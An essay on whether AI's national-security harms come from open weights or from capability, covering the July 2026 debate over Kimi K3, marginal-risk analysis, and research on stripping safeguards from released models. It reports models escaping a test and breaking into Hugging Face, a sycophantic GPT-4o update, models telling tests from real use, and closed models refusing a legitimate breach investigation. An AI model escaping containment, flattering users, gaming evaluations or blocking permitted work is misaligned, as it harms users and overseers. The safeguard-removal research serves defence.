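# Whether AI's national-security harms come from open weights or from capability itself

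## Open and closed models, and the claim in dispute

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls, and everyone else uses it through a service such as a chat website. Both kinds can write software, answer questions about biology and look for security flaws in computer systems. Governments are deciding whether to restrict open-weight models. They usually cite national security, since someone might use such a model to make a biological weapon or break into a power company, or a rival state might gain from its spread. But a closed model of the same ability might do much the same damage. If so, banning downloads would leave the danger in place and take away something that many people find useful.

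### Weights, services and downloads

Training a model means adjusting a huge set of numbers until the model gives useful answers. The finished numbers are its weights, and a person who downloads a model gets a file of them. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes, many times the memory of a home computer, so not everyone who can download K3 can run it. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power, owned or rented, can run it without needing anything more from Moonshot.

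K3's first days show how the two routes differ. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, Scientific American reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. At that point Moonshot alone decided who could use K3, and how much. It planned to publish the weights by 27 July, after which other organisations could host the model on their own machines, alter it and offer it to anyone. A developer can read or refuse the requests that customers send to its service, and can close their accounts, but it receives no requests from people who run the weights at home or in a rented data centre.

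"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source", although press reports often use them interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open-source software, defines open-source AI by the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system, as it explains in *Openness Made All of This Possible*. A developer who publishes weights may keep the training data and source code private, and may forbid certain uses in the licence. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the data and code are not. Their definition is better for a question about security, because an attacker needs the weights and is unlikely to respect a licence. A rule written for "open-source AI" could miss a freely downloadable model because its licence is too strict to qualify.

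To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse some requests, filter what users ask and what the model answers, monitor use and ban accounts. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The other safeguards are part of the developer's service, so they don't come with a downloaded model.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, often on a small set of examples. It can add a skill or remove refusals. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Because it requires only those outputs, a company can transfer abilities from a closed model to its own by sending the closed model's service many questions, even though the weights stay private. Fox Business reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling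 Fable 5, a closed model from the American developer Anthropic.

### Five properties of open models

Kapoor and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers from universities, companies and civil society, name five properties that separate open models from closed ones.

- **Broader access.** More people can get the model. A developer may try to limit who receives the weights, but Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in 2023 showed how hard such limits are to enforce. Lack of skill and the price of computing still keep many people out.
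- **Easier customization.** Users can change the weights themselves. Besides fine-tuning a model they can prune it, which means cutting out parts, or store its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines. Closed developers allow some fine-tuning, on their own terms and usually at a higher price.
- **Local running.** A hospital or a bank can use the model on its own hardware without sending confidential records to another company.
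- **Irreversible release.** The developer can ask the sites that distribute the weights to stop. It cannot reach the copies that people already have, and those people can pass them on.
- **Weaker monitoring.** By default the developer does not see what anyone does with the model, whether they run it on their own machines, on a general cloud service or through a company that specialises in hosting models.

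Some of these differences are sharper than others. Hosting companies know which models they serve, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them, but no hosting company is involved when a user runs the model privately. The difference in customization is also one of degree. Kapoor and colleagues point out that users can strip safeguards from a closed model too, if its developer lets them fine-tune it.

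Irreversibility is much closer to all or nothing. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. No developer could have carried out an equivalent order for a model already on thousands of other people's computers.

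Kapoor and colleagues trace the benefits of open models to the same five properties. Scientists need the weights to study a model's internal workings, and they need a version that the developer cannot retire to repeat an experiment. Running a model locally can also matter for security. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in during July 2026, the leading closed models refused to process the attackers' commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware, as Uren describes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). A control that removes one of the five properties to prevent a harm will usually also deprive someone of a benefit like these.

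Kapoor and colleagues deliberately left greater capability off the list. They expected more capable models to bring more potential for misuse, but they treated that as a feature of AI models in general. Models have become far more capable since the paper appeared in February 2024. The five properties still apply because they describe what happens when a developer releases a model's weights, which has not changed.

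### The letters of July 2026

Kimi K3 made this a political question. Moonshot said the model rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 20 July, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that parts of the US government had revived efforts to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Three statements of position followed within a week, and they agree more than the dispute around them suggests.

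The first came from the Little Tech Association, a new group of about 200 American startups and small technology companies, including the encrypted email provider Proton and the startup investor Y Combinator. On 22 July it wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Kratsios. According to *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* in Herald Business, the letter argued that American leadership needs strong American open-weight models and continued access to those already available worldwide, and that the government should choose targeted safeguards over a blanket ban. One member, the founder Suhail Doshi, told Politico that a ban would make hundreds of companies close at once, though this figure is part of a lobbying campaign and may be exaggerated. The association did not dismiss the security case, and its director, Harry Godfrey, asked for the most precise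 measure that could "legitimately address security concerns" without raising costs or restricting access.

The association's best argument was that if Washington stopped American companies from downloading Chinese models, people in other countries would still download them, so the models would spread anyway. That seems right, and it is a strong reason to oppose this particular ban, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the models are. If K3 could help someone build a weapon, the fact that it will spread regardless would be a reason to worry more.

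Two days later, a coalition led by Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia's first copy of the letter had 25 signatories, among them Meta, IBM and Palantir. Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models. The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot, as Shepard noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights let organisations build on advanced models without training their own, that competition lowers prices, and that customers who hold a model cannot be locked in to one supplier.

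They also conceded, as their allies seldom do, that open weights "carry real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control the weights after release and altered versions are hard to trace or undo. But they argued against prohibition for two reasons. First, defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers'. Second, keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. Outsiders can breach or misuse a closed model and may be unable to see when it fails, while many independent researchers can examine an open model and improve its safeguards.

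The signatories offered no measurements for any of this and relied on the history of open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison is limited because the people at risk from a software flaw are the ones running the software, so they have every reason to install a fix. A better safeguard for an open-weight model is meant to stop the person running it, who can simply keep the old copy.

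Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July in a post published by Anthropic. Anthropic was the only leading American developer to decline to sign the industry letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some critics had accused it of wanting a ban, but Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated one. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and he agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

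He then separated two dangers. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that Chinese developers train in secret and give only to the army and the security ministry. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will pursue aims their makers did not intend. Here he thinks open weights "do potentially present a higher risk", because developers can hardly apply safeguards to them or monitor their use and cannot withdraw them. But he thinks a ban on use by American businesses would not reduce that risk, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

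Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He admitted that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the American testing framework that followed in August is voluntary and leaves out open models.

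The same test can have different consequences for open and closed models. If testers find that a model gives real help with making a pathogen, the developer of a closed model can add filters and monitoring and then offer the service. The developer of an open model has fewer options, because people who download the weights may be able to remove its safeguards. Amodei wants testing to settle whether open models pose more risk and whether developers can reduce it, and he mentions early research on training methods that might help. If those methods don't work, his proposal would probably block the release of some highly capable open models while allowing similar closed ones.

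He disagreed openly with the signatories, doubting that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with ordinary materials, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute. The signatories had argued from cybersecurity. Each side could be right about its own example, which is a good reason to distrust any general statement about whether openness favours defence.

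Each side's argument also suits its business, as Axios, in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, and Forlini, in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), both point out. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, and startups want cheap models to build on, while Anthropic and OpenAI make their money selling access to closed models, which free downloads undercut. The list of signatories doesn't reliably show what each company wants. OpenAI signed, but the New York Times reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Times report, which cites current and former officials and industry figures, is hard to reconcile with Amodei's post.

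### The question for any proposed control

On the day of Amodei's post, Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models for security work. In the announcement, which Axios quotes, Nvidia conceded that people can misuse open models but said the risks "are not unique to open systems". That is the central claim in dispute. The Open Source Initiative went further, citing research that it said found no evidence that open-weight models are more vulnerable to misuse than closed ones. This is weak reassurance, because Kapoor and colleagues had concluded in 2024 that most existing studies did not properly measure the difference.

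Nvidia signed a letter calling the risks of open models "distinct" three days before it called them "not unique". The two statements are compatible if they refer to different things. Misuse and accidents also happen with closed models. In July, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face after getting out of a test that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Open weights are distinct because the developer loses control of the model after release. OpenAI could shut its models down, but it could not have stopped copies run by strangers. An official who says that open models threaten cybersecurity may mean their hacking ability or the loss of control over it, and the two call for different rules.

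Judging a proposed control therefore requires asking whether each harm its supporters name would remain if the same model were closed. Comparing Kimi K3 with Fable 5 doesn't isolate the effect of openness, because the models differ in country, ability and form of release, and any of these could explain a difference in danger. To see what openness adds, one has to compare K3 as a download with K3 as a service that only Moonshot runs, since both versions would be equally good at finding security flaws and come from the same Beijing company.

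## Stating the harm and choosing the comparison

The claim "Open models threaten national security" is too vague to test on Kimi K3 or any other model. K3 might be far more dangerous as a download than as a service when one attacker uses it, but no more dangerous when another does. So the first step is to state the claim more precisely, including who the attacker is, and the second is to choose the comparison.

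### Turning a worry into a claim

A checkable claim names an actor, an act, a target and the property of openness that allegedly adds to the harm. Suppose the claim is that a criminal gang with competent programmers but no AI researchers will find unknown flaws in a water company's pump software more often with a downloaded model than through the developer's service, because it can fine-tune away the downloaded model's refusals. This would be false if the gang could get the same help from the service by posing as a security firm, or if the model were too weak for the job even without its refusals.

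Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to spell out how an attacker would carry out the misuse and with what resources, since a lone hacker and a state-backed team work differently. How much an attacker gains from open weights depends heavily on those resources. A state that can train its own models, or steal someone else's weights, loses little if downloads stop. A lone amateur may be unable to run a model of K3's size. Open weights probably matter most to attackers between these two extremes.

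A statement of the harm must also specify the act precisely. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often lump different threats together as "cybersecurity", although writing malware and searching for software flaws need separate analyses. The target matters because it determines which defences the attacker faces.

Identifying which property causes a harm helps officials choose a remedy. Hosting companies might make up for some of the lost monitoring, but only a decision before release can address irreversibility. An official who can't connect the harm to any of the five properties of open models should suspect that openness isn't the cause.

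An appendix to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), shows how specific a claim can be. It contains a template for the case where a person inside the country builds a weapon with a model's help. The template grades the person by training, from a specialised doctorate down to an average adult, and the materials by how hard they are to buy, from a heavily regulated supplier down to a local shop. Each combination comes with possible responses. For example, if someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the suggested response is for the government to consider restricting either certain classes of model or the materials.

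The template doesn't include any property of openness, and its restriction on models covers both open weights and closed services. This is consistent, because NTIA described the danger as coming from what the model can do. An official who wanted to use the template to justify a rule on open weights alone would have to specify how openness contributes to the danger.

### The marginal-risk framework

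Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already pose. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it, which they adapted from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats:

1. Identify the threat, as above.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Fraudsters sent deceptive emails long before anyone could download a language model.
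3. Describe the existing defences. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk on top of this.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, including with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

They then checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps. The studies covered tailored scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. The risk analysis was incomplete in six of the seven. Showing that an open model gives accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic isn't enough, for instance, because that information is also on the internet.

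Kapoor and colleagues were careful to say that an incomplete study may still have reached the right conclusion, but doesn't establish on its own that open models increase the risk. Advocates of openness sometimes forget that such a study doesn't rule out an increase either.

The framework can also be used to show that openness adds risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases, and for sexual images of real people they judged the marginal risk considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person. Someone with no skill can then produce the pictures, often on a laptop or phone. Developers of closed image models can enforce limits that users of open ones easily get around.

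They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and a closed developer would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a defender's. Their stated assumptions included that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not drastically shift the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved so much since 2024 that the low rating needs to be checked again.

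*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open models add relative to closed ones, but it cites Kapoor and colleagues for this, so it shouldn't count as a separate finding.

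### How NTIA used marginal risk

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. NTIA invited comments, received 332, and published its report in July 2024. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk met three conditions:

- It is greater when a model's weights are widely available than when they are not.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller AI models.
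- Future open models would add it over and above the open models already released.

NTIA included the last condition because a restriction works best on weights that are not yet public.

Under these conditions, a danger that open and closed models share equally doesn't count as marginal, however large it is. That makes sense in a report about openness, and NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It wanted the government to manage the risks of both open and closed models. But someone who reads only "low marginal risk" in a summary could easily conclude that a model is safe.

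NTIA weighed three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It thought restrictions might make biological weapons harder to design and deny rival countries models to build on. Restrictions might also slow safety research and drive investment and talent abroad, and would achieve little if other countries kept publishing weights. Promoting openness would have left the government less able to understand or prepare for new risks.

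NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government monitor the risks by collecting evidence and comparing it with thresholds set for each risk. If marginal risks came to substantially outweigh marginal benefits, NTIA said, the government should consider acting, possibly by restricting weights. It also argued that an immediate ban would cut off much of the evidence needed to judge whether a ban was right. It admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

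The weak point of this plan is timing, as NTIA said. Researchers mostly study models that developers have released, so the evidence for restricting a model might arrive only after its release, when restriction can no longer do much. NTIA proposed testing closed models, because their abilities tend to appear in open models months or years later, an interval it called the "policymaking runway". The recommendation therefore depends on the runway being long enough to act in, and on a closed model being the first to show the dangerous ability. If an open model showed it first, the government would have no warning.

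### Splitting the added harm in two

NTIA's first two conditions involve different comparisons, and simple arithmetic keeps them apart. Take one specific claim, such as the one about the gang and the water company, and consider its expected harm, which is the damage from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. Let H0 be the expected harm if the model didn't exist, Hc the expected harm if its developer offers it only as a closed service, and Ho the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights. Then

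Ho − H0 = (Hc − H0) + (Ho − Hc)

The total harm the open release adds is Ho − H0. Hc − H0 is the part due to capability, since it would occur even if the weights stayed private. Ho − Hc is the part due to openness. Hc and Ho refer to the same model released in different ways, for example K3 as a service and K3 as a download.

Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that H0 is 10, Hc is 14 and Ho is 16. The open release adds 6, of which 4 is due to capability and 2 to openness, so openness accounts for a third. Now suppose that Hc is 10.5 and the other two numbers stay the same. The release still adds 6, but capability accounts for only 0.5 of it and openness for 5.5, or about 92%. A perfectly effective rule that kept the weights private would prevent a third of the added harm in the first case and nearly all of it in the second. Someone who knew only that the open model raised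 the harm from 10 to 16 couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Openness adds harm only when the model has a dangerous ability to spread, so "92% due to openness" doesn't mean that openness is dangerous by itself. If a model is useless for finding software flaws, publishing its weights doesn't help the gang find any, and H0, Hc and Ho are all 10. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the presence of another. Ho − Hc is the harm that capability and openness together add beyond what capability adds alone.

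If the developer could leave the dangerous ability out of the model, that would prevent all 6 units of added harm in both cases. Closing the weights would prevent 2 units in one case and 5.5 in the other. The percentages therefore measure how much of the added harm closure would prevent, and another remedy could prevent more.

The openness term can also be negative. All three figures already account for defenders' use of the model, so if publishing the weights helped water companies find and fix flaws faster than it helped gangs exploit them, Ho would be lower than Hc. The Microsoft and Nvidia letter makes roughly this claim about cybersecurity, which is consistent with the arithmetic.

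Nobody has reliable values for these quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a method that first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement, and then estimates what the models add. The first estimate is close to H0. A regulator still needs separate estimates of Hc and Ho, and Hc is especially hard to estimate because it depends on how well the closed service's safeguards work against a determined attacker. If H0 is 10 and Ho is 16, raising Hc from 10.5 to 14 cuts the share due to openness from 92% to 33%.

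Even so, a rough comparison may be more trustworthy than a rough total. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, 2025) note that catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to quantify absolute risk well, but differences between two situations can still be meaningful. An expert who has no idea how likely an attack on a water company is might still have good reason to think that a content filter would stop most of the gang's requests.

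### Four verdicts

The comparison leads to one of four verdicts on a claim. A *capability harm* occurs about equally whether a model of this ability has open or closed weights. A *harm increased by openness* also occurs with closed models, but becomes more likely or larger when developers release the weights. A *harm that requires openness* would not occur if the developer offered the same model only as a controlled service. The table gives invented numbers for each of these, with a total of 6 in every row.

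| Verdict | H0 | Hc | Ho | Due to capability | Due to openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability harm | 10 | 15.8 | 16 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Harm increased by openness | 10 | 14 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Harm increased by openness (nearly all of it) | 10 | 10.5 | 16 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Harm that requires openness | 10 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 6 |

The boundaries are matters of judgement. An official could reasonably treat 10, 10.5 and 16 as a harm that requires openness for most purposes, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how small a difference counts as "about equally". Publishing the estimated range along with the verdict is more honest, because it lets others see how close the call was.

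An *origin harm* results from who made or controls a model. It can't be seen in the table because each row holds the developer constant. Finding it requires comparing two models with equal ability and the same form of release but different makers. For example, a foreign government might read the documents that American companies send to a foreign developer's model. Closing the weights would make this worse, because customers would have to use the developer's own service, whereas a company that downloads the model can keep its documents on its own computers.

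Each verdict applies only to a specific claim about harm. K3 could cause a capability harm when one kind of attacker uses it against one kind of target, but a harm increased by openness when the attacker or the target is different. An official who wants to restrict K3 on several grounds has to make the comparison separately for each one.

### Comparisons that mislead

Many arguments about open models rely only on comparing a model with a search engine or with no AI at all. This comparison measures Ho − H0, the total added harm. A result close to zero suggests that neither the open nor the closed version adds much harm, unless there is reason to think that openness is offsetting harm from capability. A large result shows that the model is dangerous, but not whether the harm comes from openness or capability. An argument for a rule that applies only to open weights therefore also needs a comparison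 with the closed version.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a closed service is safe. An analyst who does this sets Hc equal to H0 and attributes the whole increase in harm to openness. With the values 10, 14 and 16, that would be 6 units when the true figure is 2. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is intrinsically safer, and they want analysts to examine the closed service's actual defences, which users sometimes get past. Hc should be the harm that would occur with the safeguards as they work in practice.

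Comparing each new model with the most dangerous one already available raises a harder problem. OpenAI did something like this before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares them with existing closed models and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI could do little to intervene after release, so it gave more weight than in earlier releases to how much the models would add to existing malicious capabilities. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than what people could already get. Transformer objected that this standard shifts as new models are released, and pointed out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable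 evaluations.

The comparison does show whether this particular release makes things worse, which is worth knowing, but small additions build up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that expected harm starts at 10 and each new release adds 0.5 to the harm from whatever is already out. No release raises the harm by more than 5%, and each developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor. After twelve releases the harm is 16, as high as in the earlier examples, though no one ever decided to accept that level.

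*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline is fixed, for instance at 2023 technology. A "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available, so it rises with every release. AI developers often haven't made clear which one they mean. Under a post-AI baseline, every model can look acceptable while the combined risk becomes intolerable.

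Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, found the same habit in company policies. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, at least six of which referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some of these frameworks allowed a company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similar model with weaker ones. They compared this to an airline asking a regulator to let it do less about safety because a competitor had killed more passengers, and doubted that the regulator would agree.

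They also argue that a model no more capable than its rivals can still add risk. An attacker may not know that the more dangerous model exists, or may find it hard to switch to, particularly if that means moving from a closed service to an open model. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful together than either alone. So if an equally capable open model is already available, that is a good reason to expect a new model to add little risk, but it doesn't guarantee it.

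For a proposed rule, the solution is to compare the world with the rule to the world without it, across all the releases it would cover. Blocking one open model while eleven equally capable ones stay available would achieve almost nothing, so a release-by-release analysis would miss the benefit of blocking the whole class, which might be considerable if other countries did the same. Reporting the total against a fixed date also helps, because it makes someone responsible for noticing when the total has risen from 10 to 16.

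### Who has to prove what

Some critics reject the idea of marginal risk altogether. The post *marginal risk is bs*, on the forum LessWrong, calls it an excuse for continuing to build dangerous systems. It gives the example of a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. That risk would still be unacceptable if another laboratory were just as careless.

A reader replied with an invented example showing that a marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is unacceptable. In it, three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI able to kill everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The probability of catastrophe is about 89%. With two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

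A related objection, which matters more for governments, is that requiring proof of marginal risk before restricting open weights makes the cautious side produce evidence that mostly doesn't exist yet. NTIA put the burden of proof on that side, writing that restrictions on access "should require significant evidence of risk". Waiting for that evidence is risky when a release can't be reversed. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. It adds that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

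Measuring marginal risk doesn't settle who must do the measuring. A government could require a developer to show that Ho − Hc is small before it publishes any weights. That rule would be strict and precautionary, and it would rest entirely on marginal risk. The LessWrong post is right that other people's recklessness is a poor excuse, but its objection is to comparing a model with other developers' models. Comparing a model with a closed version of itself doesn't excuse anyone, because the harm due to capability is still counted.

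Officials also need this comparison when they act as a precaution. Suppose the true level of harm is 10 without the model, 14 with a closed service and 16 with downloadable weights. If an official bans downloads, two thirds of the added harm would continue through the closed service, and the official might believe the problem was solved.

This reply works better in principle than in practice. Comparisons cost money, and the organisations best placed to make them are often the ones that want to release the model. In a RAND publication, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four, and most met none. If a rule doesn't say what happens when nobody has done the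 comparison, the lack of evidence will favour release by default. That seems tolerable for modest harms that society can repair. For a harm that could kill very large numbers of people, it makes more sense to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish the weights.

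## How much protection closed access gives

The third step is to estimate Ho − Hc, the protection lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. This difference depends on how long safeguards last in a released model and how well a closed service's safeguards work against the same attacker.

### What a developer gives up

Suppose the criminal gang from the earlier example asks a closed model to find flaws in the water company's pump software. The developer can interfere in five ways that it loses once the weights are public:

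- It can filter requests and answers.
- It can watch for patterns. One question about pump software looks harmless, but a thousand automated ones about the same company do not.
- It can ban the gang's accounts, or demand proof of identity before opening them.
- It can patch the service after learning of a new trick, and every user gets the fix at once.
- It can withdraw the model.

In April 2025, OpenAI returned to the previous version of its GPT-4o model after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recounts.

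Which of these measures help depends on how long an attacker needs the model. A filter can stop the first dangerous answer, but monitoring can usually detect a pattern only after some misuse has happened, and a ban comes later still. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the filter if one answer is enough to cause the harm, while all five measures have a chance to work if the attacker needs the model's help for weeks.

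A developer can keep some of this protection for a while through staged release, which means offering a model as a service first and publishing the weights once it has seen how people misuse the model. *Open Technical Problems* examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and found no mention of staged release.

### How long safeguards last in a released model

People soon remove the refusals trained into open models. Transformer reported that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models with their guardrails deliberately removed. Hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release. This matters for estimating what an unskilled attacker can do, because the attacker can download a model from which someone else has already removed the refusals.

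Researchers have tried to make removal harder through unlearning, which trains a finished model to suppress dangerous knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The most resistant methods lasted several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Fine-tuning probably undoes unlearning because this kind of training hides knowledge without erasing it.

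A more promising idea is to leave the dangerous material out of training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). One model was trained on all the text. For the others, a list of keywords flagged documents that might concern biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the text in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A milder filter used a second program in the final phase to keep flagged documents that were harmless, and dropped about 5% of the text in that phase. Running that program used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

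O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with exam questions that experts had written as a harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. A model could score 46% on the original exam by always choosing the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would score 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their general knowledge showed no loss.

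The filtered models substantially resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the unlearning methods withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly broke the unlearning methods but did not restore any of the filtered models' missing biology knowledge. That is useful in itself, since companies routinely fine-tune open models for ordinary reasons.

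The results had clear limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged. A filtered model could still use an answer contained in a scientific abstract it was given. An unlearning method could block this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. It is uncertain how much this matters, because a person who can find the right paper may not need the model. The models were also small and not trained to chat, and passing an exam is very different from making a weapon. A better attack might have succeeded sooner.

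Filtering also seems to work only for some harms. It can keep a model from learning facts that appear in a small share of documents. It does much less to stop a model from producing toxic text or agreeing to harmful requests, which don't require specialised knowledge. For hacking, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats it as an open question whether filtering can remove attack skills without also removing defence skills. I expect this to be difficult, since finding a flaw is the first step in both exploiting and fixing it.

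O'Brien and colleagues say ten thousand steps is not a lot, because anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands more. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the computing cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter at under $100, provided that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. Obtaining that text may be the main obstacle, though nobody knows how good it has to be. The collection used in these experiments, together with its exam questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

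Maiwald and colleagues then examined a case where the data is easy to get. They trained models on protein sequences but left out those of viruses. This made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predicting viral proteins and left them about as good at everything else. Retraining on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored the lost ability for no more than about $80 of rented computing, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The cost rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. The models also learned little about a family of viruses without seeing its sequences, which suggests that controlling access to the data could add protection that filtering alone does not.

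Other researchers are making the method stronger. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed words and word fragments instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 as much compute. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression of medical knowledge during training. To catch up with an unfiltered model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

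If that factor of 20 carried over to the *Deep Ignorance* models, the computing cost would rise from under $100 to under $2,000. A gang could easily afford that, although finding 20 times as much relevant text might be harder. It is also unclear whether these results hold for the much larger models that worry governments. Kimi K3, for example, is about 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models and over 1,500 times the size of Rathi and Radford's largest model.

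Developers report little use of these methods. For six of the ten model families that *Open Technical Problems* examined, developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, often in only a few sentences. No developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering, and only gpt-oss came with tests of what happens when someone tampers with it. Developers may have done more than they reported, but unless a developer provides evidence to the contrary, an official estimating Ho should assume that a moderately skilled attacker will use the model without its safeguards.

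### How closed safeguards fail

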